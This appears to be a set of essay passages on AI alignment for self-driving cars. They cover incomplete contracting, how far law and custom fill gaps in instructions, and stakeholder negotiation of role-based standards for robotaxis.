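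Contracts between people work even when they are incomplete, because law and shared custom supply the missing terms. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that finds a vase in its path while carrying boxes across a room. A human worker would walk around the vase without being told to, knowing that the employer wouldn't want it broken. A robot that scores points only for moving boxes has no such knowledge. The paper concludes that researchers should try to build systems that can fill gaps as people do.

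Hogan filled a gap in this way when he slowed for a manoeuvre he had never seen before. A human driver told not to hold up buses would likewise understand that this doesn't mean driving past one while children are getting off. On this account, improving a car's grasp of ordinary expectations is engineering, but some of what the car learns is values.

Law and custom can both guide a car where its instructions are incomplete, but they sometimes differ. At an empty junction, for example, the law requires a full stop, while custom allows a rolling one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why a car needs guidance from outside its instructions, but a developer still has to decide whether to follow law or custom when they conflict.

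*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. For a robotaxi, this would give pedestrians and neighbours a say alongside the company and its passengers. The proposal is attractive as an answer to who should decide, but the even split over speeding in the British consultation suggests that agreement would be hard to reach.
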